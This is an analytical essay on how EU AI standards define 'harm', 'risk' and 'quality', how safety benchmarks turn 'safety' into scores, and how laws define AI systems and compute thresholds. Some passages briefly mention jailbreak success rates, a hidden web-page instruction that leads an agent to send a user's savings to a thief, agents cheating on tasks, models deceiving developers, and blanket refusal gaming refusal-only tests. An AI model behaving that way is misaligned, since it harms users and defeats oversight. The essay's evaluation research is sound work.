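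Changing the definition of "harm" also changes every term that depends on it. The risk draft defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, so a chemical that can hurt only fish is no longer a hazard. CEN credits its definition of "risk" to Guide 51 and lists no modification, but the definition covers different cases because it contains the word "harm". The draft also copies Guide 51's definition of a "hazardous situation", in which people, property or the environment are exposed to hazards. The words "property or the environment" now add little to that definition, since anything that threatens only property or the environment is not a hazard.

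The quality draft differs from the risk draft because it borrowed from an earlier version. CEN-CENELEC credits its definition of harm to clause 3.3 of prEN 18228, which was then a working draft. By May 2026 the committee had moved that entry to clause 3.6.3 and taken out property and the environment. Other entries differ too:

| Term | Risk draft, May 2026 | Quality draft, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
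| Risk | probability of harm, combined with the severity of "that harm" | probability of harm, combined with the severity of "that event" |
| Severity | measures the possible consequences of a hazard | measures the possible consequences of harm |
| Affected person | someone the system "adversely" impacts | someone the system impacts |

An applicant who gets a job thanks to the software is an affected person under the quality draft but not under the risk draft, so the drafts differ on whom a company should consult. The two meanings of "harm" could also cause trouble inside a company that follows both documents. If the owner of the greenhouse complains, complaints staff would record a harm that the risk managers might never have considered. A company can avoid this problem by using the wider definition throughout.

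### Two readings of "safety"

A note under "harm" in CEN's risk draft gives two meanings of "safety". In product-safety standards, it means the absence of unacceptable risk. In the draft itself, it means protection from harm caused by using the AI system.

The committee probably needed the second meaning, protection from harm, because the Act refers to risks to "health, safety and fundamental rights". Under the first meaning, a risk to safety would be a risk to the absence of unacceptable risk, which makes no sense. But the second meaning makes the phrase repetitive. The draft's "harm" consists of damage to health and interference with rights, so protection from harm already includes health and fundamental rights.

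A system can be safe under one meaning but not the other. A tumour detector that misses one tumour in 1,000 is safe in the first sense if society accepts that rate, but not in the second, because it does not fully protect patients from harm. The draft calls for companies to reduce risk to an acceptable level rather than to zero, so its procedures follow the first meaning, although the note adopts the second.

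### "Quality", "performance" and a missing qualifier

ISO 9000, the vocabulary of quality management, defines quality as the degree to which a thing's characteristics meet requirements, including what customers expect. CEN-CENELEC's quality draft defines quality as a set of characteristics that fulfils regulatory requirements, and a note explains that this means complying with the AI Act.

Clumsy hiring software therefore has quality if it meets every legal requirement, and software that employers love lacks it if it keeps no logs. The drafters also made quality all or nothing by deleting "degree", so one compliant product can't have more of it than another. The definition works inside the document, where readers can see the warning in the note, but a buyer who sees a certificate for "quality management" could mistake it for praise of the product.

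The quality draft defines "performance" better, using two entries with qualifiers in angle brackets, as ISO 704 recommends. Performance means a measurable result when applied to a quality management system, and the ability to achieve the intended purpose, as in the Act, when applied to an AI system. A company can therefore report that its management system performs well, because staff answered every complaint within a week, while its hiring software performs badly.

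CEN's risk draft keeps only the Act's sense of "performance", an ability, but adds a note that performance can relate to "quantitative or qualitative findings". ISO's vocabulary and the quality draft attach that note to the other sense, a measurable result. A finding can be a measurable result but not an ability. The source line doesn't give the note's origin.

The quality draft has separate entries for the different meanings of "performance", but CEN-CENELEC defines "risk" only once, in terms of harm. Clause 6.1 then requires companies to address risks that could stop the quality management system from achieving its intended results, such as a shortage of trained staff. That is ISO 31000's meaning, since the threat is to an objective. A note warns readers not to confuse these risks with the risks of the AI system, but someone who looks up the definition may never read it. Two entries, "risk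 (quality management system)" and "risk (AI system)", would have been clearer.

### EN 18286 and the new timetable

The vote on the final text of EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Since the draft, the scope has dropped "improvement" from the subjects covered, and it now states that the standard is mainly for organisations that put high-risk systems on the market or into service. The entry still displays sample pages from the October 2025 draft, but these don't show whether the draft's definitions of "quality", "harm" or "risk" survived. Readers who need the current wording can find it in the published standard.

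In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) correctly called EN 18286 the first harmonised European standard for the purposes of the AI Act. But the presumption of conformity began only on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). A company that took "harmonised" to mean "legally sufficient" in July would have relied on the standard three months too early.

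The presumption is also limited to what the standard covers. An annex to the October 2025 draft made the part on risk management depend on a separate risk management system that complies with Article 9 of the Act. The committee is writing prEN 18228 for that purpose, and CEN does not expect to publish it until 30 March 2027. Until the Commission cites it, companies have to show in another way that they comply with Article 9.

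The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed most of the AI Act's high-risk obligations by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2028. If the risk standard appears on schedule, companies will have about eight months to apply it before the first deadline, minus the time the Commission takes to cite it.

### What outsiders can find out

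The source line for "harm" shows that the committee deleted property and the environment from the definition, but gives no reason. Outsiders can't easily find out why, because CEN and CENELEC do not release working documents outside the participating bodies, and their code of conduct restricts participants from disclosing each other's identities or employers. By the time a draft reaches public enquiry, the committee has already chosen its definitions.

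Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil-society group, complained to the Ombudsman about this secrecy in July 2025 and argued that large technology companies dominated the committee. The European Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the members in a survey of JTC 21. The official member list does not give employers, so outsiders can't use it to check either claim.

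The Commission also argued that a draft standard is not part of EU law and has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites the standard. This is a reasonable ground for treating drafts and finished standards differently. But once a standard is cited, a company's legal position can depend on definitions that a private committee chose in closed meetings.

On 25 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration. The summary of the decision in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency. A useful first step for definitions would be to publish a sentence explaining each substantial change.

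### Why the standards are late

According to CEN's catalogue, the risk draft was due to go to enquiry on 12 February 2025 but went on 7 May 2026, almost 15 months late. EU legislators said in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* that they were postponing the high-risk obligations because the standards were late and because member states were late in setting up their own authorities and procedures for checking compliance. Neither reason explains why the standards were late.

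The European Commission requested standards for the EU AI Act in May 2023, more than a year before the Act took effect, and revised the request in 2025 to match the final law. The standards committee therefore spent about two years working from a request that the Commission later replaced.

The committees were also slow to agree. In 2024 the JRC reported that they had often struggled to settle which new projects the Act required and what each should cover. The report is the most direct evidence about the causes, but the JRC is part of the Commission, which had an interest in blaming the committees rather than its own requests.

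Test methods were another obstacle. The JRC noted that existing international standards did not address many modern systems, including generative AI, and that it might be impossible to set accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system. But the European Commission checks whether a standard's tests are reproducible and whether its wording leaves "no room for arbitrary choices". A committee can't easily meet these criteria if researchers have not agreed on how to test something. This problem is greatest for accuracy and robustness, which are among the subjects furthest behind. New projects on them began only in August 2026.

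Terminology contributed to the delay most clearly through ISO/IEC 42001. The committee could have adopted that standard, which existed in December 2023, if it had suited the Act. Instead, the committee wrote a new one, which reached its final vote in 2026. But the two meanings of "risk" reflected a real disagreement about whom the standard should protect. The drafters needed only a line or two to change the definition of "harm". Procedures for protecting people outside the company took much longer to write, and the committee would have needed them whatever terms it used.

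When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, the main problems it found were the level of detail in the technical requirements, the way the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Conflicting definitions, such as the two versions of "harm", may have contributed to the second problem, but the Commission did not mention them.

EN 18286 was the first standard that the Commission cited, even though its drafters had to replace an ISO standard and redefine "quality". This suggests that terminology was not the main cause of delay. EN 18286 covers company procedures, and a standard of that kind is probably easier to complete than one on accuracy because it doesn't need a test that works for both tumour detectors and hiring software.

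## What safety benchmarks measure when safety is undefined

A benchmark has to produce a score, so its designer can't wait for researchers to agree on a test, as a standards committee can. If nobody has settled what "safety" means, the designer defines it through many small choices, such as which questions to ask the model and whether a half-helpful answer counts as a failure. Two designers who choose differently can both publish a "safety score", and a buyer who sees only the scores can't tell that they measure different properties.

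### From a word to a score

Benchmark designers usually turn a word such as "safety" into a score in six steps. They choose a concept, define it, divide it into categories, write test items, set a rule for scoring answers, and combine the results. Designers can lose part of the word's meaning at each step. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes all six steps for a chatbot benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit group of companies and academics.

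The benchmark measures how well a chatbot resists prompts that invite dangerous, illegal or undesirable answers. It leaves out harm that no prompt invites, such as harm from a model pursuing a goal of its own. It also assesses the content of answers rather than the risk they pose. Its list of hazards "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm", so a good score is weak evidence of how often people get hurt.

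Under the written definition, an acceptable answer about violent crime may describe the crime but may not "enable, encourage, or endorse" it, and "enable" has borderline cases. For medical, legal, financial and election advice, the definition replaces safety with an easier check for a disclaimer. The people who label answers do not judge whether the advice is true. A chatbot that recommends a dangerously wrong dose can therefore pass if it adds "ask your doctor", while one that gives the correct dose without the disclaimer fails.

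The twelve categories include violent crimes, privacy, hate and "indiscriminate weapons". Version 1.0 omits bias, which the designers were still studying, and environmental damage, which they considered untestable.

The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each category. They imitate two kinds of user, one who asks outright and one who offers an excuse, such as being a safety researcher. Neither is an expert attacker, and each exchange is a single question and answer, so the benchmark's score describes how a model responds to fairly ordinary users. In a related pilot study, a company that adapted its prompts to the model raised their effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds.

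Several language models then label each answer as violating or not. The designers tuned this group to miss as few violations as possible, so it wrongly flags many acceptable answers. The label also doesn't record how severe a violation is, so a chatbot with 60 violations in 12,000 answers scores 0.5% whether it wrote 60 pornographic stories or explained 60 times how to make nerve gas. Only the separate results for each category would show the difference.

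Finally, the score is converted into one of five grades. "Excellent" requires a violation rate of 0.1% or less. The other four grades depend on how the chatbot's rate compares with that of a reference system based on the best small open models. "Good" means between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's rate. A chatbot with violations in 2% of its answers is therefore "Good" if the reference's rate is also 2%, but if the reference improves to 1%, the same chatbot drops to "Fair".

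A chatbot that refused every request would get the top grade on jailbreak tests that only count refusals. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) avoids this with an index that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The same chatbot could therefore rank near the top on one safety measure and much lower on the other.

### Construct validity

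Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity, or how far a test measures what it is said to measure, for properties that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, list several ways to check it:

| Type of validity | Question | Example for a chatbot safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the test look right at first sight? | A test of bomb-making requests does; a spelling test does not. |
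| Content | Do the items cover every important part of the property? | A test without questions on self-harm may not. |
| Ecological | Do the test conditions resemble real use? | Single questions do not resemble a month of conversations. |
| Predictive | Do scores predict later results? | Models with better scores should cause fewer incidents. |
| Convergent | Do scores agree with other tests of the same property? | Two privacy tests should rank models similarly. |
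| Discriminant | Do scores differ from those on tests of other properties? | A bias test should not rank models just as a reasoning test does. |

A precise definition does not guarantee a valid measurement. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) imagine a test that counts an answer as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Anybody could apply this definition without error, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

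Bean and colleagues used these ideas to review 445 benchmarks for language models. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, filtered them with keywords and a language model, and had 29 experts examine those that remained. Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they measured, but the experts classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested, so about 41% of the papers gave a widely accepted definition. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity.

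These figures mostly cover benchmarks that test ability. Reasoning was a common subject, while alignment made up 8.1% of the sample, or about 36 papers. Bean and colleagues report that alignment benchmarks often target contested notions such as "harmlessness". Their own categories also have borderline cases. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement score was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

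### The review of 210 safety benchmarks

A second review looked only at safety. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, searched conference papers and preprints and coded 210 benchmarks by hand:

| Finding | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only risks that are already known and understood | 170 | 81% |
| Relies mainly or wholly on pass-fail rates | 166 | 79% |
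| Uses isolated, single exchanges | 143 | 68% |
| Grounds its definitions or measures in an established framework, a regulation or a social standard | 79 | 38% |
| Grades the severity of harm | 36 | 17% |
| Grades severity and justifies the grades | 14 | 7% |

The 38% counts only benchmarks that cite a law or a framework. The other 131 aren't necessarily vague, because a designer can define "toxic" clearly without citing either. The missing severity grades are a more direct problem, because risk depends on severity as well as likelihood, and a pass-fail rate measures at most the likelihood.

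Yu and colleagues stopped adding benchmarks when they no longer found new patterns. This method works well for identifying kinds of fault but poorly for estimating how common each one is, and they describe their counts as indicative. They also used Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition of AI safety, so their sample includes work on fairness and privacy. A narrower definition would have produced a different sample and probably different percentages.

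They also argue that a refusal rate is misleading unless people know how common each kind of request is. Their remedy is to multiply the share of test prompts that a model does not refuse by the share of real conversations that involve such requests. For Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, the corrected figures are:

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Unrefused requests per query |
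|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | about 1 in 91,000 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | about 1 in 15,000 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | about 1 in 830 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | about 1 in 87 |

The main table in the current version of the paper swaps both the refusal rates and the results for violence and sexual content. Multiplying the printed inputs therefore gives about 1.5 × 10<sup>−3</sup> for violence, where the table has 1.15 × 10<sup>−2</sup>, and about 9.0 × 10<sup>−3</sup> for sexual content, where it has 1.2 × 10<sup>−3</sup>. The appendix has the numbers in the right places. The mistake does not weaken the argument, but a reader of the main table would conclude that violence was the most frequent problem, when sexual content was nearly ten times as frequent.

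The corrected figures are still rough. They are based on the assumption that a model refuses real requests as often as test prompts, and the conversations come from users who may not be typical. They also don't measure severity, and one workable attack plan may matter more than thousands of erotic stories.

Benchmark designers may soon have a common scale for severity, at least for jailbreaks. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed one that resembles the scale security teams use for software flaws. It grades jailbreaks by what an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

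### Three attack success rates from the same answers

The scoring rule can matter more than any other part of a benchmark. Suppose testers send 200 disguised forbidden requests to two chatbots and sort the answers by content.

| Answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 100 | 140 |
| Vague or wrong answer | 40 | 4 |
| Correct information that any search engine would find | 36 | 8 |
| Specific instructions that would work | 24 | 48 |

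The attack success rate is the share of requests for which the attack succeeds, but "succeeds" could mean at least three things:

| Definition of success | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not refuse | 100/200 = 50% | 60/200 = 30% |
| The answer contains correct information on the forbidden subject | 60/200 = 30% | 56/200 = 28% |
| The answer contains instructions that would work | 24/200 = 12% | 48/200 = 24% |

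Model B looks much safer under the first definition and half as safe under the last. No tester made an error, and each rate measures something worth knowing. A company worried about its reputation may care about any answer that isn't a refusal, while a police force would care about instructions that work.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, found an even wider range in real data. They gave 13 open models the prompts from five benchmarks, all with harm categories based on AI companies' usage policies, and scored every answer with all five benchmarks' methods. For the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, its own method rated about 97% of answers unsafe, because it counts almost anything that looks like an answer as unsafe. The other methods rated about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same answers unsafe. The lowest figure came from JailbreakBench's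 method, which requires specific harmful details.

Part of that range may come from poor scoring rather than different definitions. Each method combines a written rule with a particular language model that applies it, and ForbiddenQuestions uses an old, small model. But even without ForbiddenQuestions, the highest rate is nearly four times the lowest.

The scoring method also affected how the models ranked. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places, but one model that developers had adapted for finance ranged across nine positions. Buyers are most likely to need a benchmark for models in the middle, because the extremes are obvious without one. Changing the scoring method generally moved the results more than changing the prompts did, but this held for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell treat it as suggestive.

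Their design holds the answers fixed, which shows how much of a contradiction between benchmarks comes from the scoring. Benchmarks normally differ in both prompts and scoring, and *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) gives this as one reason why tests of AI agents reach contradictory conclusions.

The number of attempts is another hidden part of the definition. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which a new attack succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. For each request, the new attack could pick the most promising of 392 answers, while the older one got a single answer. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries (1 − 0.99<sup>392</sup>). The comparison therefore doesn't show that the new attack was better.

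They also sent undisguised requests to an older Llama model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers vary a lot, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best specialised attack in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, with similar but not identical scoring. Much of the success credited to clever attacks may therefore have come from repeated tries. Success in 392 tries is still a sensible measure of what a patient criminal could achieve, but it is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary conversation goes wrong.

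### Safetywashing

A safety benchmark can also measure how capable a model is in general. To check for this, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) collected dozens of models' scores on standard tests of ability, such as mathematics and general knowledge, and combined them into one capability score, weighted to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. It then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, and 0% means they are unrelated.

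Ren and colleagues found that two alignment benchmarks had correlations of 78.7% and 62.1% with capability, while the average correlation between two tests of ability was 67.5%. Both benchmarks reward answers that people prefer, and people tend to prefer answers from more capable models. Ren and colleagues concluded that these benchmarks largely measured capability. A company could therefore practise safetywashing just by training a larger model and advertising its higher "safety" score. Ren and colleagues advised designers to report how strongly a new benchmark correlates with capability.

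However, a property can correlate with capability and still be a safety property. More expensive cars usually have better brakes, so braking test scores would correlate with price, but the test would still measure braking. Ren and colleagues themselves note that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents. The correlation may also arise because the companies that can afford the largest models can also afford the most safety training. The models Ren and colleagues studied ranged from half a billion parameters to at least 70 billion. A range that wide tends to raise correlations, so the benchmarks might separate safety from capability better among models of similar size.

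The disagreement is partly about the definition of safety. Ren and colleagues want AI safety research to mean work on goals that are "empirically separable" from general capability progress. This suits a funder who wants to pay for improvements that would not happen anyway. But a hospital choosing a chatbot has no reason to care whether the model makes fewer dangerous mistakes because of safety research or because it is larger. The correlations are therefore good evidence against advertising general capability gains as progress in safety research, but they don't show that the benchmarks are useless for safety.

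*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them on safety. It grouped benchmarks that claimed to measure similar things and compared how they ranked the models. Ability benchmarks agreed with each other fairly well, but benchmarks in the same safety group, such as refusal or bias, often agreed only weakly or not at all.

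Some of the safety benchmarks tracked capability. For example, a question in the bias test BBQ describes a man and a woman who go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model may pick the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Models' ranking by BBQ accuracy was closer to their ranking on reasoning tests than to their ranking on other bias tests. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model. On the privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks, more capable models tended to do worse, so a company could not improve those scores through capability alone.

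Desai and colleagues warn against treating weak agreement between safety benchmarks as proof that the benchmarks are bad. Doctors score a newborn's heart rate, breathing and three other signs and add up the results, although the signs need not rise and fall together. "Safety" may be a similar composite. Models that did better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse at answering harmless ones. If both abilities belong to safety, two valid safety benchmarks can disagree completely.

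### Hazard categories that do not match

The categories also differ, so comparing results category by category does not avoid these problems. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) found at least ten category schemes that are not equivalent to one another.

AILuminate has one list of hazards. *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, instead uses something close to facet analysis. It classifies each unsafe run three times: by the source of the risk (8 categories), by how the agent failed (14) and by the harm that resulted (10). Some of AILuminate's categories have a partner among the harms, but others do not:

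| AILuminate | Nearest harm in *ATBench* | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | privacy | close |
| Defamation | reputational | AILuminate is narrower; a true secret can also ruin a reputation |
| Indiscriminate weapons | physical | AILuminate is narrower |
| Nonviolent crimes | financial, security and others | one category splits into several; fraud and hacking part ways |
| Specialised advice | no single harm | depends on a missing disclaimer; bad advice could cost money or a life |
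| no category | fairness | AILuminate 1.0 leaves out bias |

Nobody can convert a score for "nonviolent crimes" into a score for financial harm without re-sorting the individual answers. Even re-sorting wouldn't work for "specialised advice", because testers never recorded whether the advice was wrong. The schemes also cover different events. If a hidden instruction on a web page makes an agent send its user's savings to a thief, the three-way scheme covers the source, the failure and the harm. AILuminate doesn't cover the event, because it tests what a chatbot writes in reply to one prompt.

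AILuminate's own categories also overlap. An answer that endorses violence against people of one race belongs under both hate and violent crimes. The benchmark assigns each violation to the category of the prompt, so if a question about defamation produces advice on fraud, the defamation score gets worse. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

Another current collection, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, has nine risk areas. It reports chemical and biological weapons separately, whereas AILuminate combines both with nuclear, radiological and explosive weapons. It also has a "loss of control" area, which includes agents that cheat to complete ordinary tasks. AILuminate has nothing similar, so a company could have excellent AILuminate grades in all twelve categories and still have a serious problem with cheating agents.

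Benchmark categories with the same name can also measure different things. Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared how different benchmarks ranked the models within the same category. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy. Some of the "privacy" prompts were questions about how surveillance cameras or data breaches can expose private information. Under AILuminate, an answer violates privacy only if it contains somebody's sensitive information, so a general explanation of data breaches would pass.

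One response is to adopt a common list of categories, as *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic, does by following MLCommons. Many organisations still use their own. A shared list makes results easier to compare, but every benchmark that uses it has the same omissions. Researchers who translate between lists can at least keep the original labels, so that anyone who disagrees with the translation can redo it. The survey of training datasets does this, and calls such a translation "a documented judgment, not a measurement".

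### Vagueness, sampling and plain error

Better statistics would fix some of these faults but not others. In the invented example, model A gave working instructions in 12% of 200 answers, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. With 20,000 answers the margin would be less than half a point, but model A's three success rates would still be about 50%, 30% and 12%, because they measure different things. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the papers they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

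| Fault | Kind | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No fact settles whether a half-helpful answer "enables" a crime | vagueness | set a cut-off, or count borderline answers separately |
| Two testers mean different things by "attack success" | ambiguity | give the two rates different names |
| The test has too few prompts | sampling | add prompts |
| The prompts are unlike real requests | sampling | draw prompts from real use |
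| One attack gets 392 tries and another gets one | unequal comparison | give both the same number |
| The scoring model makes more mistakes on one chatbot than on another | measurement error | check its accuracy on each chatbot |
| Two rows of a table are swapped | clerical error | correct the table |

Measurement error can look like a real difference in safety. If *a* is the true success rate, *t* the share of true successes that the scoring model catches and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then on average

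measured rate = *t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the scoring model is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured success rates are still 60% and 46%, because the scoring model makes different errors on each system. On the first, it catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 30% of failed attacks as successes. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly counts 16%.

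The two kinds of fault are connected, because nobody can calculate *t* or *f* without first deciding which answers are true successes. Where people disagree about that, the scoring model's "accuracy" is uncertain. AILuminate's designers trained some of their scoring models on answers that three people had labelled, using the majority label. A two-to-one vote may mean that one person was careless or that the answer was borderline, but the majority label doesn't distinguish between these cases.

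Chouldechova and colleagues examined an earlier study that used ten prompts on political activities, all supposedly against OpenAI's rules. They judged that answering one would clearly break the rules, answering two others would not, and the remaining seven were borderline. A tester could therefore honestly report any number of harmful prompts from one to eight. A clearer rule about political activities would narrow that range, but adding a thousand similar prompts would not.

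## What legal texts define and what they leave open

A benchmark designer can report borderline answers separately, but a judge has to decide each case for one side or the other. Legislators can define a term tightly to settle some cases in advance, or choose a looser term and let a regulator, a standards committee or a court settle cases as they arise.

### Core and penumbra

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the problem in a 1958 essay with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but people can debate whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called the clear cases the core of a term's meaning and the debatable ones its penumbra. A dictionary can't settle a case in the penumbra, so the judge has to consider what the rule should achieve. If the aim is to protect walkers, a judge might ban an electric scooter but allow a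 toy car.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart argued that legislators can't eliminate borderline cases because they can't foresee every case and haven't decided what they want in the ones they didn't foresee. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, for example, had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them during the negotiations.

The American legal scholar Lon Fuller replied that even the core depends on a rule's purpose. If veterans put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial, a judge may doubt that the ban applies, even though the truck is plainly a vehicle. Drafters can sometimes address such cases in advance. Three US state laws require AI developers to report some cases in which a model deceives them. The laws exclude deception in a test that the developer designed to provoke it, which could otherwise count as a safety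 incident even though the test had worked.

Legislators have most reason to be exact about terms that determine whom a law applies to, because people need to know whether it covers them before they act. Maas (2023), in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, cites the legal scholar Jonas Schuett's requirements that a legal definition cover neither too much nor too little and be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Precision and flexibility often conflict. Maas also warns that many courts give legal terms their ordinary meaning, so a judge may not understand "frontier AI" as specialists do.

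Looser terms suit duties whose content depends on the product. For example, Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of robustness, and legislators left the definition of that level largely to standards.

### A broad functional definition: "AI system"

In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, defined AI systems by what they do, whatever their design. Under its definition, an AI system makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined" objectives. In November 2023 the OECD dropped "human-defined", added "content" to the outputs, and said that the system infers how to produce them. The new version fits chatbots better, because they produce content and can learn objectives from training data without anyone writing them down. The AI Act uses nearly the same definition.

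The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the AI Act's definition into seven elements. Some exclude almost nothing, since all software runs on a machine and adaptiveness after deployment is optional because the Act uses the word "may". Inference, which the guidelines call a "key, indispensable condition", excludes most software. It covers programs that learn from data and programs that reason from knowledge encoded by experts.

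The guidelines then describe four groups of software outside the definition: some tools for mathematical optimisation, basic data processing, classical heuristics (such as a chess program that searches through possible moves) and simple prediction (such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average). Applied to software that ranks job applicants, they give roughly these results:

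| How the program ranks applicants | AI system? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| sorts them by years of experience | no | basic data processing |
| adds points under ten fixed rules that a recruiter wrote | probably not | people alone defined the rules |
| draws conclusions from 500 rules that expert recruiters wrote | probably | expert system |
| learns from past hiring decisions, using logistic regression (a simple statistical method) | probably | learns from labelled data |
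| gives everyone last year's average score | no | simple prediction |

The second and third programs form a sorites series. If rules are added to a scoring sheet one at a time, nobody can say which rule turns it into an expert system. Yet the provider of the expert system may have to meet every high-risk requirement, while the provider of the scoring sheet may have to meet none.

The fourth program's status is doubtful for another reason. The guidelines exclude systems that improve or speed up established methods "such as linear or logistic regression", on the grounds that these systems don't go beyond basic data processing. But the guidelines also define basic data processing as involving no learning, and logistic regression learns its weights from data. The most sensible reading is that the exclusion covers software that speeds up a calculation, not software that judges people. The European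 Commission also treats many years of established use as a sign that a system is outside the definition. A provider could therefore argue that an old hiring program is exempt even though a new one that works the same way is covered.

The exclusion for simple prediction depends on performance. Read literally, it covers any system whose results a basic statistical rule could match. An expensive neural network that predicts no better than an average would fall outside the definition until its developer improved its predictions.

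In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected to the European Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system as soon as they first appeared. The text adopted that July still rules out any exhaustive list or automatic test. It isn't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. In *Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*, the Commission promises to update the guidelines as new cases arise.

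These faults matter less than they might, because the definition is only the first test. The Act's duties depend on narrower categories such as "high-risk", and the European Commission points out that most AI systems will face no requirements under it. The maker of a spam filter can therefore usually ignore whether it meets the definition. But hiring is a high-risk use, so the maker of the fourth hiring program can avoid the duties only if the program falls outside the definition.

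### A numerical threshold: "systemic risk"

A number can make a line much sharper, but legislators first have to decide what to count. According to Maas, "general-purpose AI" became a cornerstone of the AI Act, while "frontier AI" became the main term of the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit. The first usually means AI that people can adapt to many tasks its makers did not specifically design it for. The second had at least three rival definitions in 2023:

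- models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, such as 10<sup>26</sup> operations
- models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones
- models with particular dangerous abilities, such as designing chemical weapons.

The AI Act combines the first two. It imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm that is specific to models with "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. This definition is vague, because models can match each other in some tasks and not in others, so the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single calculations such as a multiplication).

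A common estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the pieces of text that the model reads in training. Two invented models of the same size can therefore fall on opposite sides of the line:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| Training text | 18 trillion tokens | 15 trillion tokens |
| Training compute | 1.08 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 9.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
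| Presumption | applies | does not apply |
| First duty | notify the Commission within two weeks | none beyond those for all general-purpose models |
| How the result can change | the provider can argue that this model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk | the Commission can designate the model because of its capabilities or reach |

Model A's provider also has to test the model against attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Model B may be just as capable, since 3 trillion more tokens of text would probably make little difference. The last row of the table covers such cases. It corrects some of the errors that come from relying on a number, but it also means model B's provider can't be certain of staying outside the rules.

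The three US state laws use a compute threshold without this flexibility. State officials cannot designate a model below it as a frontier model, however dangerous the model is, and developers cannot argue for an exemption for a model above it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. New York and Illinois use the same figure. The wording repeats President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

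A model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations is therefore presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but isn't a frontier model in any of the three states. The same was true of GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, if its training used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, as one definition in Maas's review implies.

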